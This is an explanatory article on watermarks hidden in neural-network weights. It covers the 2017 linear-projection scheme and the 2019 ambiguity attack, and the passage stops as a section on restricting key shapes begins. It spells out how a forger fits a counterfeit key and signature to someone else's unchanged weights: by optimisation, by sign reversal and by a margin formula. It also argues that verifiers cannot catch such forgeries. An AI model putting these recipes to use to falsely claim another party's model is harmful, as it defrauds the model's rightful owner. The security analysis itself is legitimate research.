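# Forging signatures for watermarks embedded in neural network weights

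## How a signature is written into a network's weights and read back

A weight watermark is a string of bits that the owner of a neural network hides in the network's numerical parameters to prove later where a copy came from. Anyone with a secret key can read the string. The first such scheme appeared in 2017, and it holds up well against ordinary changes to the network. But in 2019 Lixin Fan, Kam Woh Ng and Chee Seng Chan showed that a thief can leave a stolen network unchanged and compute a second key and bit string that pass the same test. This is possible because of how the scheme writes and reads its bits.

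### Weights, training and proof of ownership

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers to produce an answer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes on the results. Two networks of identical design can be good at completely different tasks solely because their weights differ.

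Training is the search for good weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answers on a set of examples are from the correct ones. An optimiser calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. People usually modify the network after training. Fine-tuning resumes the training, usually on new data, to adapt the network to a related task. Pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, which saves memory and computation. People can do either without meaning to remove a watermark, but both change the weights that would hold one.

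Good weights are expensive to train but cost almost nothing to copy. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first weight watermark when a very deep image classifier took several weeks to train on the latest hardware. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, at around $40 million. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the 2017 paper, argued that a company's competitive advantage lies in its weights more than in its architecture, since two firms can train the same published design on different data and get products of different quality. It set aside the question of whether copyright law covers weights.

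A mark in a network's weights goes wherever the weights go, whereas a thief would delete an owner's name from the file's description. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) explains that a network often has far more weights than its task needs. Many different settings of the weights therefore do the job about equally well, and the owner can choose one that also encodes a message.

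The verifier, who checks the claim, needs access to the disputed model's weights, the secret key, and the signature, which is the bit string the claimant says is embedded in the weights. The claimant must also say which layer to check. Li and colleagues class this as white-box reading. Nagai and colleagues concede that the test can't be run if the thief keeps the network on a private server and sells only its answers. Other watermarks are designed for that situation and make a network respond in a recognizable way to chosen inputs.

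### Reading the bits

Uchida and colleagues embedded their watermark in a single convolutional layer of an image classifier. Such a layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the image, each detecting one pattern. In their main test case, the layer has 64 filters, each 3 weights high, 3 wide and 64 deep, which gives 576 weights per filter and 36,864 in all.

The first step is to average the layer's 64 filters position by position. The first value of the carrier vector w is the mean of the filters' first weights, the second is the mean of their second weights, and so on, which gives M = 576 values. Anyone can shuffle the filters and rearrange the next layer to match without changing what the network computes, and because w is an average, shuffling doesn't change it either.

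Next comes the key X, a matrix with T rows and M columns, one row for each bit of the signature b. A 256-bit signature takes 256 rows of 576 numbers. To read bit j, the verifier multiplies each carrier value by the matching number in row j, adds up the 576 products and looks at the sign:

b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and b_j = 0 otherwise.

This is the entire reading rule, called a linear projection decoder. In a toy case, the carrier vector is w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and the key has two rows, (1, 2, −0.5) and (0.5, −1, 1). The first row gives 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the first bit is 0. The second gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the second bit is 1.

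The decoder returns bits for any network, marked or not. When Uchida and colleagues read an unmarked network, 53.1% of the bits disagreed with their signature, about what coin tosses would give. The bits are therefore evidence only if they match a signature that the claimant has named. The detection rate is the share of that signature's bits that the decoder returns. If coin tosses decided the bits, the chance of a 100% detection rate on a 256-bit signature would be 1 in 2^256, or roughly 1 in 10^77. Such a match is overwhelming evidence, provided the claimant chose X and b without first looking at w.

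### Writing the bits

One way for an owner to get the signs right is to take a finished network and shift w directly, moving it no further than necessary. When Uchida and colleagues tried this, a small shift left 32% of the bits wrong, and a shift large enough to correct all of them raised the classifier's test error from 8.04% to 10.57%.

Their solution was to write the signature while the network trains. The optimiser minimises a sum of two losses:

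E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

Here E₀ is the ordinary loss for the task, E_R is a penalty for bits that are read incorrectly, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. They used λ = 0.01.

The penalty needs a smooth version of the threshold, because an optimiser cannot follow a rule that jumps from 0 to 1. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) supplies it. It comes close to 1 for large positive x and close to 0 for large negative x, and it equals 0.5 at the threshold itself. Writing y_j = σ(Σ_i X_ji w_i), the penalty is the binary cross-entropy between the signature and these smoothed bits:

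E_R(w) = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

Only one of the two terms counts for each bit. Where the signature has a 1, the penalty is −log y_j, which is tiny if the projected value lies well above zero and grows steadily as the value falls below it. Where the signature has a 0, the same holds with the signs reversed. Differentiating gives the direction in which the penalty pushes each carrier value:

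∂E_R/∂w_i = Σ_j (y_j − b_j) X_ji

Each bit shifts w along its own row of the key, and the shift is larger the more wrong the bit is. In the toy case, suppose the owner wants the signature (1, 1). The first bit currently reads 0. One step of size 0.1 against this gradient moves w to about (0.273, −0.025, 0.408). The first projected value is now 0.018, just above zero, and the second is 0.57, so both bits read 1. In a real network, the weights of all the filters shift slightly to move their averages, and the task loss E₀ also affects these shifts.

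Training changes w, while X stays fixed. Uchida and colleagues warn that this may confuse people, because the formula is identical to the one for training a single-layer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural classifier. In a perceptron, w would be the input and X would be learned. In the watermark, X is a secret key that the owner picks beforehand, and w holds the signature. The owner chooses this division of roles, which the mathematics doesn't require.

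If the penalty's weight, λ, is too small, some bits of the signature can be wrong. When the standards body MPAI (2026) re-tested the scheme on two other image classifiers, setting λ to 0.001 left 14% of the bits wrong in one and 25% in the other, while every setting from 0.01 to 1 gave no errors.

An owner can also add a signature to a network that is already trained. Uchida and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, and the marked network had a test error of 7.70%, against 7.66% for the same fine-tuning without a mark. They also did it without the correct labels for the training images, using the trained network's own predictions instead (7.75% with the mark, 7.86% without). So anyone with the weights and suitable data can mark a finished network by training it further, with almost no loss of accuracy.

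### Three designs for the key

X can be any matrix of the right shape, and Uchida and colleagues compared three ways of filling it. A direct key has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so each bit is the sign of one carrier value. A difference key has one 1 and one −1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so each bit indicates which of two carrier values is larger. A random key has entries drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, so each bit depends on all 576 carrier values.

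They trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The signature had 256 bits.

| Key | Test error | Embedding loss E_R | Effect on the layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 8.04% | – | – |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 | Many weights become large, with a peak near 2 |
| Difference | 8.37% | 0.062 | Most weights move away from zero, up or down |
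| Random | 7.97% | 0.000476 | No significant change in the distribution |

The differences in test error are small, and the 7.97% figure does not show that a watermark improves a classifier. The embedding losses differ much more. They must be averages per bit, although the formula is a sum, because each wrong bit adds at least 0.69 to the sum and the unmarked network, with 53.1% of its bits wrong, scored only 1.066. An average loss can be converted into a margin, the distance between a projected value and the threshold. A loss of 0.124 corresponds to a margin of about 2.0, which fits the peak near 2 that the direct key produced. The random key's loss corresponds to a margin of about 7.6.

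The random key reaches its larger margin with smaller changes to the carrier values because it spreads the margin over 576 products, each of which need contribute only 0.013 on average. With a direct key, one carrier value has to supply the whole margin. The random key also hides the mark better, since the other two designs are easy to spot in a histogram of the weights. Uchida and colleagues used the random key in everything that followed.

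The signature in all these runs was 256 ones. With a random key, that is no easier than any other signature, because flipping the signs in a row of the key turns a required 1 into a required 0 and leaves the row exactly as random as before. With the direct key, however, the all-ones signature caused the weights to pile up on the positive side.

### What counted as success in 2017

Uchida and colleagues adapted their requirements from the older field of image watermarking. There are five:

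- Fidelity: the mark should not make the network worse at its task.
- Robustness: the mark should survive modifications such as fine-tuning and compression.
- Capacity: the scheme should be able to hold a large amount of information.
- Security: the mark should in general be secret, and unauthorised parties should not access, read or modify it.
- Efficiency: embedding and extraction should be fast.

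The test errors above are the evidence for fidelity. On efficiency, reading the signature takes one matrix multiplication, and MPAI found that writing it increased training time by about 17% on average. Capacity depends on the length of the carrier vector. Uchida and colleagues advise keeping the signature shorter than w, though this is a little stricter than their own results require. Nagai and colleagues report that 1,024 bits in 576 values still read back without error, with thinner margins, but that 28% of the bits were wrong when the signature had 2,048.

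Uchida and colleagues focused mainly on robustness, with good results. The 256-bit signature survived a second full round of training on CIFAR-10 with no bit errors, and the embedding loss rose only from 0.00048 to 0.00087. It also survived training on CIFAR-10 when the network had first learned a different set of pictures, Caltech-101. When they pruned the layer by setting the smallest 65% of its weights to zero, they could still read every bit correctly. At 80% they found two errors in 256, few enough for a standard error-correcting code to repair. Small weights contribute little to the sums that the decoder computes, so deleting them changes the projected values only slightly, usually by less than the margin needed to flip a bit. For comparison, they cite earlier compression work that had removed between 16% and 78% of the weights in convolutional layers.

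These findings have held up. MPAI found zero bit errors after up to ten further epochs (passes through the training data) and after pruning up to 90% of the weights, at which point the classifiers were nearly useless.

Some changes make the mark unreadable. Nagai and colleagues trained a fresh network from random starting weights on the marked network's predictions (distillation), and as expected, the new network did not carry the signature. Rearranging the marked network can also prevent the mark from being read. Averaging protects against reordering the filters of the marked layer, but reordering those of the layer before it still scrambles the positions in w. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, combined such shuffling with dummy neurons that leave the network's output unchanged. On four other image networks,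 this reduced the share of the 2017 mark's bits that were read correctly from 100% to between 40% and 61%. They then undid the rearrangement by finding and removing the redundant parts, which restored a perfect reading.

All of these tests check whether the owner's mark survives, as do tests of overwriting, in which an attacker trains a second signature into the same layer with a different key. The 2017 paper leaves overwriting to future work but gives a preliminary result, in which a second 256-bit signature damaged 30.9% of the first one's bits in the 576-value layer but only 0.4% in a layer with 2,304 values. Nagai and colleagues treat overwriting as an attack and test it with longer signatures. A second signature of 1,024 bits completely erased the first from the smaller layer. They argue that the attacker has to know where the mark is, so the choice of layer should be secret along with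 the key, but they admit that someone could mark every layer at once with more computation.

In that discussion they remark that an attacker might do this to "change ownership", which is the closest either paper comes to forgery. That attacker still retrains the network. Neither paper considers someone who leaves the weights unchanged and works out a new key to fit them. The security requirement doesn't cover this case either, because it protects the owner's mark from being read or altered, and a second claimant can claim the network without doing either. Later lists of requirements do include unforgeability, as *VertMark* (2026) does for language models.

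## How the 2019 attack computes a counterfeit signature

*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2019, described an attacker the earlier papers had left out, one who fits a new key to a finished network. Fan, Ng and Chan call this an ambiguity attack, a term from research on image watermarks, because it leaves two people with equally good evidence that they own the same network. The new key and bit string form a counterfeit pair, written here as X′ and b′, while the owner's are X and b.

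### What the thief has and what he can do without

Fan and colleagues call the owner Alice and the attacker Bob. Alice trains a network with her signature in it and releases it publicly, so Bob may not have to steal it. He needs the weights, which are in the file; the reading rule, which Uchida and colleagues published in 2017; and a layer to read from. Once he has chosen a layer, he averages its filters as a verifier would to get the carrier vector w.

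Bob can forge a signature even if Alice follows Nagai and colleagues' advice to keep the marked layer secret. Under the 2017 scheme, each claimant tells the verifier which layer to check, so Bob can name any layer with enough weights. If a rule fixed one layer for everybody, he would learn it from the rule. Secrecy does help against overwriting, because an attacker who wants to damage Alice's mark has to retrain the layer that holds it, but a forger has no need to damage her mark. The published tests of the forgery attack assume that Bob knows the marked layer, but the attack depends very little on this assumption.

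Bob doesn't need Alice's key or signature, or even to know that she marked the network. He also needs no training data, which matters because companies often release weights without the data. Yao and colleagues, who repeated the attack in 2025, assume the attacker has the original training data, but only their other attacks use it. They also assume his computing power is limited, reasoning that someone with plenty could train his own network and would have no reason to steal one.

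### Learning the key instead of the weights

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute w from the chosen layer and freeze it.
2. Pick a new signature b′ at random, for example 256 coin tosses.
3. Fill a new key X′ with random numbers.
4. Run an optimiser that lowers the 2017 embedding loss by adjusting X′, and stop when the decoder returns every bit of b′.

At the end of step 3 the decoder gets about half of the bits right, and step 4 corrects the rest. The loss is the one that Alice used to write her mark, and only the unknown has changed. Alice held the key fixed and let the loss move the weights, while Bob holds the weights fixed and lets it move the key. Writing y′_j for the smoothed bit σ(Σ_i X′_ji w_i) and differentiating with respect to the key gives the direction of each adjustment:

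∂E_R/∂X′_ji = (y′_j − b′_j) w_i

The optimiser adds a small multiple of w to row j of the key if the value read for bit j is too low, and subtracts a small multiple if it is too high.

In the toy network from the previous section, Alice's carrier vector after her training step was w = (0.273, −0.025, 0.408), and her key extracted the signature (1, 1) from it. Suppose Bob wants (0, 1) and draws a random key with the rows (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) and (−0.4, 0.9, 0.7). The first row gives 0.116, which reads as 1 instead of the 0 he wants. The second gives 0.154, which correctly reads as 1. One step of size 1 against the gradient changes the first row to about (0.456, 0.313, −0.316), and its projected value falls to −0.012, which reads as 0. The same step raises the second value to 0.265. Bob's key now extracts (0, 1) from the same unchanged w that gives (1, 1) under Alice's key.

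Uchida and colleagues came close to describing this method when they warned that their scheme reverses the usual roles in a perceptron. Bob restores those roles by training a one-layer perceptron on a single example, with the carrier vector as the input and b′ as the correct outputs. Memorising a single example is one of the easiest tasks for a perceptron.

### Why Bob needs no training data

Written for Bob, the total loss from Alice's training is

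E₀(w) + λE_R(w, X′)

The task loss E₀ depends on the weights w and the training images, but not on the key X′. With w frozen, E₀ is constant and its derivative with respect to X′ is zero, so Bob can leave it out of the optimisation. He therefore does not need the training images, which enter the calculation only through E₀. He also does not need to choose λ, because with one loss term left it would only rescale his steps.

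Alice had to account for the task loss when she embedded her watermark, because a poorly embedded one could reduce the classifier's accuracy. Bob's network is the same network as Alice's, so it classifies exactly as well. Fan and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that the loss on the original task is independent of the forged watermark, so testing the network's accuracy can't expose the forgery. They propose "passports", which are meant to remove that independence by making the network perform badly when someone presents a false passport.

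The forger fixes the bit string before the optimiser starts and learns only the key. The 2019 paper describes this as minimising the loss with respect to the signature, which can sound as though he adjusts the bits, but in its notation a signature is a pair made up of a key and a bit string. Yao and colleagues make this explicit by writing the key as the only variable in the minimisation.

If Bob didn't need specific bits, he could forge a signature without optimising anything. He could draw a random key, run the decoder once, and declare the output to be his signature. That pair would also pass the test, but some of its projected values would lie very close to the threshold, where a small change to the weights could flip the corresponding bits. Learning the key lets Bob choose the string, such as his company's name, and push every projected value well clear of the threshold.

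### Detection rates and cost

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10 with a genuine watermark. They forged 256-bit signatures, then fine-tuned the network on two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101. Before and after fine-tuning, they extracted signatures from the network with both the genuine and the forged keys.

| State of the network | Accuracy on its current task | Genuine signature detected | Counterfeit detected |
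|---|---|---|---|
| As trained on CIFAR-10 | 90.07% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 64.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on Caltech-101 | 74.08% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is expected, since the forger keeps going until every bit is right. In the other two rows, the counterfeit lost no bits after fine-tuning on either task. This is more informative, because fine-tuning changed the exact weights to which Bob had fitted his key, and nobody had trained his mark into the network. If the counterfeit had lost bits while the real mark held, a verifier could have settled a dispute by fine-tuning the network a little and reading it again.

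The margins explain this. The shift that fine-tuning causes in w has no particular connection with Alice's key or with Bob's, so it should disturb the two sets of projected values by similar amounts. Alice's bits hold because her training pushed the values away from zero, and Bob's optimiser did the same for his. Survival under fine-tuning was the main evidence for the watermark in 2017, and a forger gets it along with everything else. (In the same paper Fan and colleagues also forged trigger images, the specially labelled inputs that other watermarks rely on.)

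The conference paper says the attack takes at most 100 epochs of optimisation, although an epoch normally means one pass through the training data and the attack makes no such passes. The extended version reports about 50 iterations, which took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the network. That percentage implies a training time of about 33 minutes, which roughly fits the smaller of the paper's two networks, a version of the image classifier AlexNet. It trained for 200 epochs at 8.4 seconds each on one graphics card, or about 28 minutes. The larger network, ResNet-18, took 31 seconds per epoch, so 50 seconds would have been less than 1% of its training time.

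Even 50 seconds seems long for this calculation. In the AlexNet version, a 256-bit key for the widest layer has about 885,000 entries, and each step of the optimiser multiplies and adjusts each entry once or twice. A graphics card can do that in a small fraction of a second, so most of the reported time was presumably overhead. The 2.5% figure is also a poor guide to other networks, because training time varies enormously between them, while the forger's computation depends only on the length of the signature and the number of values in w. For a network that takes weeks to train, the percentage would be close to zero.

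### Can a verifier tell the keys apart?

A verifier who doubts one of the claims might look for signs that its key was produced by an optimiser. Fan and colleagues plotted histograms of the genuine and forged keys, and of the projected values the keys produce.

Inspecting the keys is a poor way to detect the forgery. Alice drew her key from a normal distribution, and Bob can start from the same distribution. Each of his bits is the sign of a sum of hundreds of products, so he can change the sum a lot by changing every entry in the corresponding row of his key slightly. The finished key still looks random. Its rows each point slightly towards or away from w, but so do the rows of Alice's key, because her training moved w until they did.

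The forgery's projected values differ from the genuine ones before thresholding, but the difference does not affect the verdict because the decoder keeps only the signs.

A stricter verifier could check the size of the margins as well, but would need to know what genuine margins look like, and that depends on how the owner embedded the mark. Margins differed widely between the key designs of 2017, and a different λ or a longer training run would change them again. If the verifier published a rule about margins, Bob could use it as a target, since he can produce whatever margins the verifier requires. He controls every entry of X′, and he can stop the optimiser early, run it longer, or give it target values instead of target bits.

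### How much the evidence covers

These results come from small networks. The AlexNet version has about 2.5 million weights and classifies 32-by-32-pixel images. Fan and colleagues tested one weight watermark, the 2017 scheme, with the watermarked layer known. They report detection rates for counterfeits after fine-tuning but not after pruning.

Later versions of the work add little on this point. The public code for *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) includes three scripts for "fake attacks", all directed at passports, and its instructions list none for forging the 2017 mark. An update in September 2022 added bug fixes, an experiment on ImageNet (a much larger image collection) and a script for a "flipping attack". The journal version, *DeepIPR* (Fan, Ng and colleagues, 2022), has a fourth author, Qiang Yang, and makes the same argument. In its abstract, the description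 of ambiguity attacks on existing watermarks changed from the conference version's "serious challenges" to "serious threats".

Yao and colleagues independently implemented the attack and ran it against the 2017 scheme in ResNet-18. They drew a random counterfeit signature, froze the weights and learned a key for it. The detection rate was 100% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *FedSOV* (2023) proves that a forger can easily find such a key for FedIPR, another watermark that stores its bits as the signs of projected weights.

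No one seems to have disputed the attack itself. In one of the three reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, the reviewer credits it with showing "an important weakness" of existing watermarks. The objections in the other two concern the passports. One reviewer pointed out that anyone who knew how the passport check worked could learn a passing passport by the same method, with the weights held fixed. Fan and colleagues reported that such attempts considerably reduced the network's accuracy, but Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) found a way to forge passports too, in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-Based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*.

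The small scale of the experiments is not a serious limitation, because the attack doesn't have to cope with the behaviour of the whole network. Bob reduces the network to a single vector w in his first step and never runs it on any input. A larger network mostly gives him a longer vector, and so more entries to adjust in every row of the key. The restriction to one watermark matters more, because the procedure needs a decoder whose loss Bob can reduce by gradient descent on the key, and other watermarks may not have one.

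### Two valid claims on one file

Suppose Alice finds her network in Bob's product and takes the case to a verifier. She hands over her key X and signature b, and Bob hands over his key X′ and signature b′. The verifier computes w from the disputed file, multiplies it by each key, and finds that all 256 bits match the corresponding signature both times.

Only Alice chose her key and signature without looking at the weights, so only her match is evidence. But a key is a table of numbers with no record of when it was made. Bob can claim that he trained the network and that Alice is the forger, and the verifier cannot tell from the test which of them to believe.

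Yao and colleagues explain why overwriting doesn't usually lead to this standoff. An attacker who trains a second mark into a stolen network without destroying the first ends up with a file that carries both. The owner can show the verifier her original file, which carries only her mark. The attacker can't show a file with only his, because every copy he has also contains hers. To get one, he would have to train a new network, which would remove his reason for stealing hers.

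Alice can't use this argument against a forged signature. Bob computed his key from her weights without changing them, so her original file passes his test as readily as the copy in his product. If she made no other changes to the weights before the release, she has no version without his signature to show. Judging by the detection rates above, fine-tuning the disputed file in front of the verifier wouldn't help her either.

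Alice may have other evidence, such as training logs, the training data, or a record of her key dated before the release. Fan and colleagues mention that owners could register their networks with a central authority, but they consider this inadequate and want a technical solution. If Alice needs a registry, the watermark is no longer enough to establish ownership by itself, which was her reason for embedding it.

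A draw in the dispute is enough for Bob, because he already has the network and is using it, and the burden of proof is on Alice. He could also start a dispute himself. The procedure doesn't use Alice's mark, so he can compute a counterfeit pair for a public network that nobody watermarked and claim the network from its owner, who has no key to show in return.

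## Why a linear decoder makes forgery cheap

The linear reading rule explains better than size why forging a signature takes little computation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to size, because the forged key and signature have far fewer entries than the network has weights. But in the smaller of their two networks, a key for the widest layer has about 885,000 entries, roughly a third of the network's 2.5 million weights, so size can't be the main reason. Their 2019 paper doesn't work through the argument from the reading rule, but readers can check it by hand.

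### Each row of the key controls one bit

The sign of the projected value x·w decides each bit, where x is the corresponding row of the key. Row j affects only bit j, so Bob can change that row freely without disturbing the rest of the signature. He can therefore forge a 256-bit signature by solving 256 separate one-bit problems.

A row drawn at random from a normal distribution gives Bob the bit he wants with probability one half. Reversing the sign of every entry in a row x turns x·w into −x·w, so one of the two rows reads as 1 and the other as 0. The only exception is when x·w is exactly zero, which practically never happens in a random draw. The distribution produces x and −x equally often, so 0 and 1 are equally likely.

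Because the decoder is linear, a forger doesn't need an optimiser. For each bit of the signature, he draws a random row x of the key matrix, computes x·w, and reverses the row's signs if the bit is wrong. This lets him choose any string as his signature, rather than having to accept whatever string a random key produces.

Take the carrier vector w = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4), and suppose Bob wants the signature 101. He draws three rows:

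| Random row | Projected value | Bit read | Bit wanted | Row in the forged key | Its projected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −2, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, −2, 1) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −0.6 |
| (−1, 1, 0, −1) | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | (1, −1, 0, 1) | 0.9 |

The first row happens to be right. He reverses the other two, and the forgery is complete.

With Uchida and colleagues' sizes, T = 256 and M = 576, Bob freely chooses 256 × 576 = 147,456 key entries while the 576 carrier values stay fixed. He multiplies each entry by its carrier value once, makes about as many additions, and reverses around 128 rows. A verifier does the same arithmetic to read a signature, except for the reversals. The marked layer applies its 36,864 weights at 1,024 positions in every picture, which takes about 37.7 million multiplications, 256 times as many as Bob's forgery.

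Bob can get each bit right before he starts on the next, so he avoids the roughly 2^256 attempts it would take to guess entire keys until one matched.

### Embedding has to satisfy every bit at once

Alice has to meet the same 256 conditions with a single vector, w. Her key stays fixed, and every change to w that corrects one bit also changes the other 255 projected values. She also has to keep the network working.

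Even without that last requirement, there is a limit to how many conditions one vector can meet. Cover (1964) derived this limit in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* for an early kind of machine classifier that uses the same rule as the decoder. The possible carrier vectors form a space with M dimensions. Each row of the key divides this space in half with a flat boundary through the origin, and the decoder reads a 1 from vectors on one side and a 0 from vectors on the other. Together, the T boundaries cut the space into regions, each corresponding to one signature that some carrier vector could hold.

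With M = 2, the boundaries are lines through the centre of a plane, and T lines make 2T regions. Three lines make 6 regions, but there are 8 possible three-bit signatures, so 2 of them are unreachable. Four lines make 8 regions for 16 signatures, so half are unreachable.

The general count comes from adding one boundary at a time. A new boundary is itself a space of M − 1 dimensions, which the T old boundaries cut into C(T, M − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Hence

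C(T + 1, M) = C(T, M) + C(T, M − 1).

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short solution of this recursion. In the notation used here it is

C(T, M) = 2 Σ_i (T − 1 choose i), with i running from 0 to M − 1.

Dividing the number of signatures that can be embedded by the 2^T possible signatures gives the probability that a randomly chosen signature can be embedded. This probability equals the chance of getting fewer than M heads in T − 1 fair coin tosses. When T = 2M, there are 2M − 1 tosses, and the chance of fewer than M heads is exactly one half. Cover therefore puts the capacity at two random conditions per adjustable weight.

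For a carrier vector of 576 values, the limit on signature length is about 1,152 bits. With a random key, a suitable vector exists for any signature of up to 576 bits. At 1,024 bits, only about one key in 30,000 has no suitable vector, but at 2,048 bits the chance that one exists is below 1 in 10^80. Uchida and colleagues' measurements in the 576-value layer fit this pattern. Their embedding loss was 0.0008 at 512 bits, 0.067 at 1,024 and 0.535 at 2,048, compared with 0.693 for an all-zero carrier vector.

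They advise keeping the signature shorter than the carrier vector because the problem otherwise becomes overdetermined. But each bit fixes only the sign of its projected value, so the 2017 scheme can hold more bits than there are weights to carry them, as Li and colleagues observe. The advice would be right if each bit fixed the exact value, since T equations in M unknowns usually have no solution once T exceeds M.

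Bob can forge a signature of any length, because each extra bit adds a row of 576 free entries to his key. The 2,048-bit signature that Alice can't embed takes him eight times as much computation as a 256-bit one. He would be safer claiming the 256-bit signature, though. Nobody could have embedded 2,048 bits in 576 values with a key chosen beforehand, so a perfect match at that length would show that he had fitted the key to the weights.

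### Demanding larger margins

Sign reversal leaves some projected values very close to zero, so an obvious repair is for the verifier to insist on a minimum margin m for every bit. The verifier would first have to regulate the scale of the keys, since otherwise Bob could multiply all his entries by ten and make every margin ten times larger. Suppose, then, that the entries have to look like draws from the standard normal distribution. Bob can still give any row exactly the margin he wants by adding a multiple of w to it:

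x′ = x + ((m − x·w) / |w|²) w

Here |w| is the length of the carrier vector w, and |w|² is the sum of its squared entries. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives x′·w = x·w + (m − x·w) = m. For a bit that should read 0, the forger uses −m in place of m.

In the example above, |w|² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.30. To raise the first row's projected value from 0.5 to 2, Bob adds 1.5/0.30 = 5 times w, which gives (2.5, −1, −1.5, 3). Its projected value is 0.75 + 0.2 − 0.15 + 1.2 = 2. No smaller change to the row would raise the value to 2. Plain gradient descent on the key also adds multiples of w to each row, so the optimiser in the 2019 attack takes many small steps towards the result this formula gives in one step.

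The change to the row is large with four entries but easy to miss with 576. A row of 576 standard normal numbers has a typical length of √576 = 24. A shift of length 1 in the direction of w raises the projected value by |w|, but the shift is only 1/24, or about 4%, of the row's length. Individual entries, typically around 1 in size, move by about 0.04. The row becomes longer by a few hundredths, while random rows already differ in length by about 0.7.

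A verifier could raise m until the changes become visible, but Alice has to pass too, and her margins are limited. Her average margin is the projected value of the average of her 256 rows, with the sign flipped on each row whose bit is 0. Because she drew the rows at random, they mostly cancel, and their average has a length of only about √(M/T) = √(576/256) = 1.5. Her average margin therefore can't be much more than 1.5|w|, however long she trains.

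Alice can therefore meet a minimum of at most about 1.5|w| on every bit, so a stricter rule would reject the owner. Bob can meet the same minimum by reversing the rows that need it and then shifting rows by at most 1.5, or about 6% of a row's length.

### Why the correlation with the weights doesn't give Bob away

Each row of Bob's finished key points slightly towards w if its bit is 1 and slightly away if its bit is 0. In an unrelated random key, about half the rows would point the wrong way. The verifier could seemingly reject any key whose rows correlate with w in this way.

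Alice's key is also aligned with w, because her training shifted w along the key's rows. Bob instead adjusted his key towards w, and a verifier can't tell from the angle between a key and w which of the two was changed.

Even a better embedding method could not remove the correlation between Alice's key and w. A bit reads as 1 exactly when its row has a positive dot product with w, so a key with no correlation would fail verification. The verifier could reject a key whose average margin is well above the ceiling of 1.5|w|, since no key drawn beforehand could reach such a margin, but Bob can choose his margins to stay below the ceiling.

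### What happens to forged bits under fine-tuning

If fine-tuning changes the carrier vector from w to w + δ, each projected value changes by x·δ. If the fine-tuning is unrelated to Bob's key, this change behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation |δ|. A forged bit survives if its margin is larger than the change, or if the change pushes the projected value further from zero.

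Bob can use the margin formula to prepare for this by setting every margin to |w|. A bit then flips only when a random change with typical size |δ| exceeds |w| in the wrong direction, so the risk depends on how far training moves the weights relative to their length. Shiromani (2026) measured this for publicly released language models in *What a Weight Update Buys*. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, moved the weights by 15% to 16% of their length. Later stages based on human preferences or reinforcement learning moved them by only about a thousandth of their length.

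If the carrier vector changes in the same proportion, a margin of |w| is more than six standard deviations under supervised fine-tuning, and the chance of losing any of the 256 bits is below one in ten million. With sign reversal alone, Bob would lose about 12 bits because some of his margins would be very small.

A forger might not need to recover every bit, because a verifier has to allow for genuine marks losing a few. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a version of AlexNet from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the detection rate of a genuine mark from the 2017 scheme fell to 92.18%. They set the threshold for their own scheme at 88.28%, or 226 bits out of 256. A forger who lost 12 bits would pass that threshold easily.

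Much heavier training can erase a forgery. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the weights of the language model Llama-2-7B with those of models that developers made by training it further. One of their measures, cosine similarity, is 1 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The last two columns below are calculated from that angle, assuming that the carrier vector turns as far as the weights as a whole. This may not hold for the averages of a particular layer.

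| Model trained from Llama-2-7B | Further training (tokens, or pieces of text) | Cosine similarity | Forged bits lost out of 256, sign reversal only | Forged bits lost, margins set to the length of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.9965 | 7 | 0 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.9390 | 29 | 1 |
| CodeLLaMA-7B | 500 billion | 0.5301 | 82 | 68 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.5052 | 85 | 71 |

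The forgery fails in the last two models, but a genuine watermark would probably fail there too. Even with margins at her maximum of 1.5|w|, Alice could expect to lose about 45 bits in CodeLLaMA-7B, which would put her below the 88.28% threshold for passing. The verifier therefore can't use heavy training to remove the forgery while keeping the genuine watermark.

### Restricting the shape of the key

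Bob's method so far requires that he can fill a row with any numbers he chooses. A verifier could remove most of that freedom by accepting only the simpler designs that Uchida and colleagues tested in 2017.

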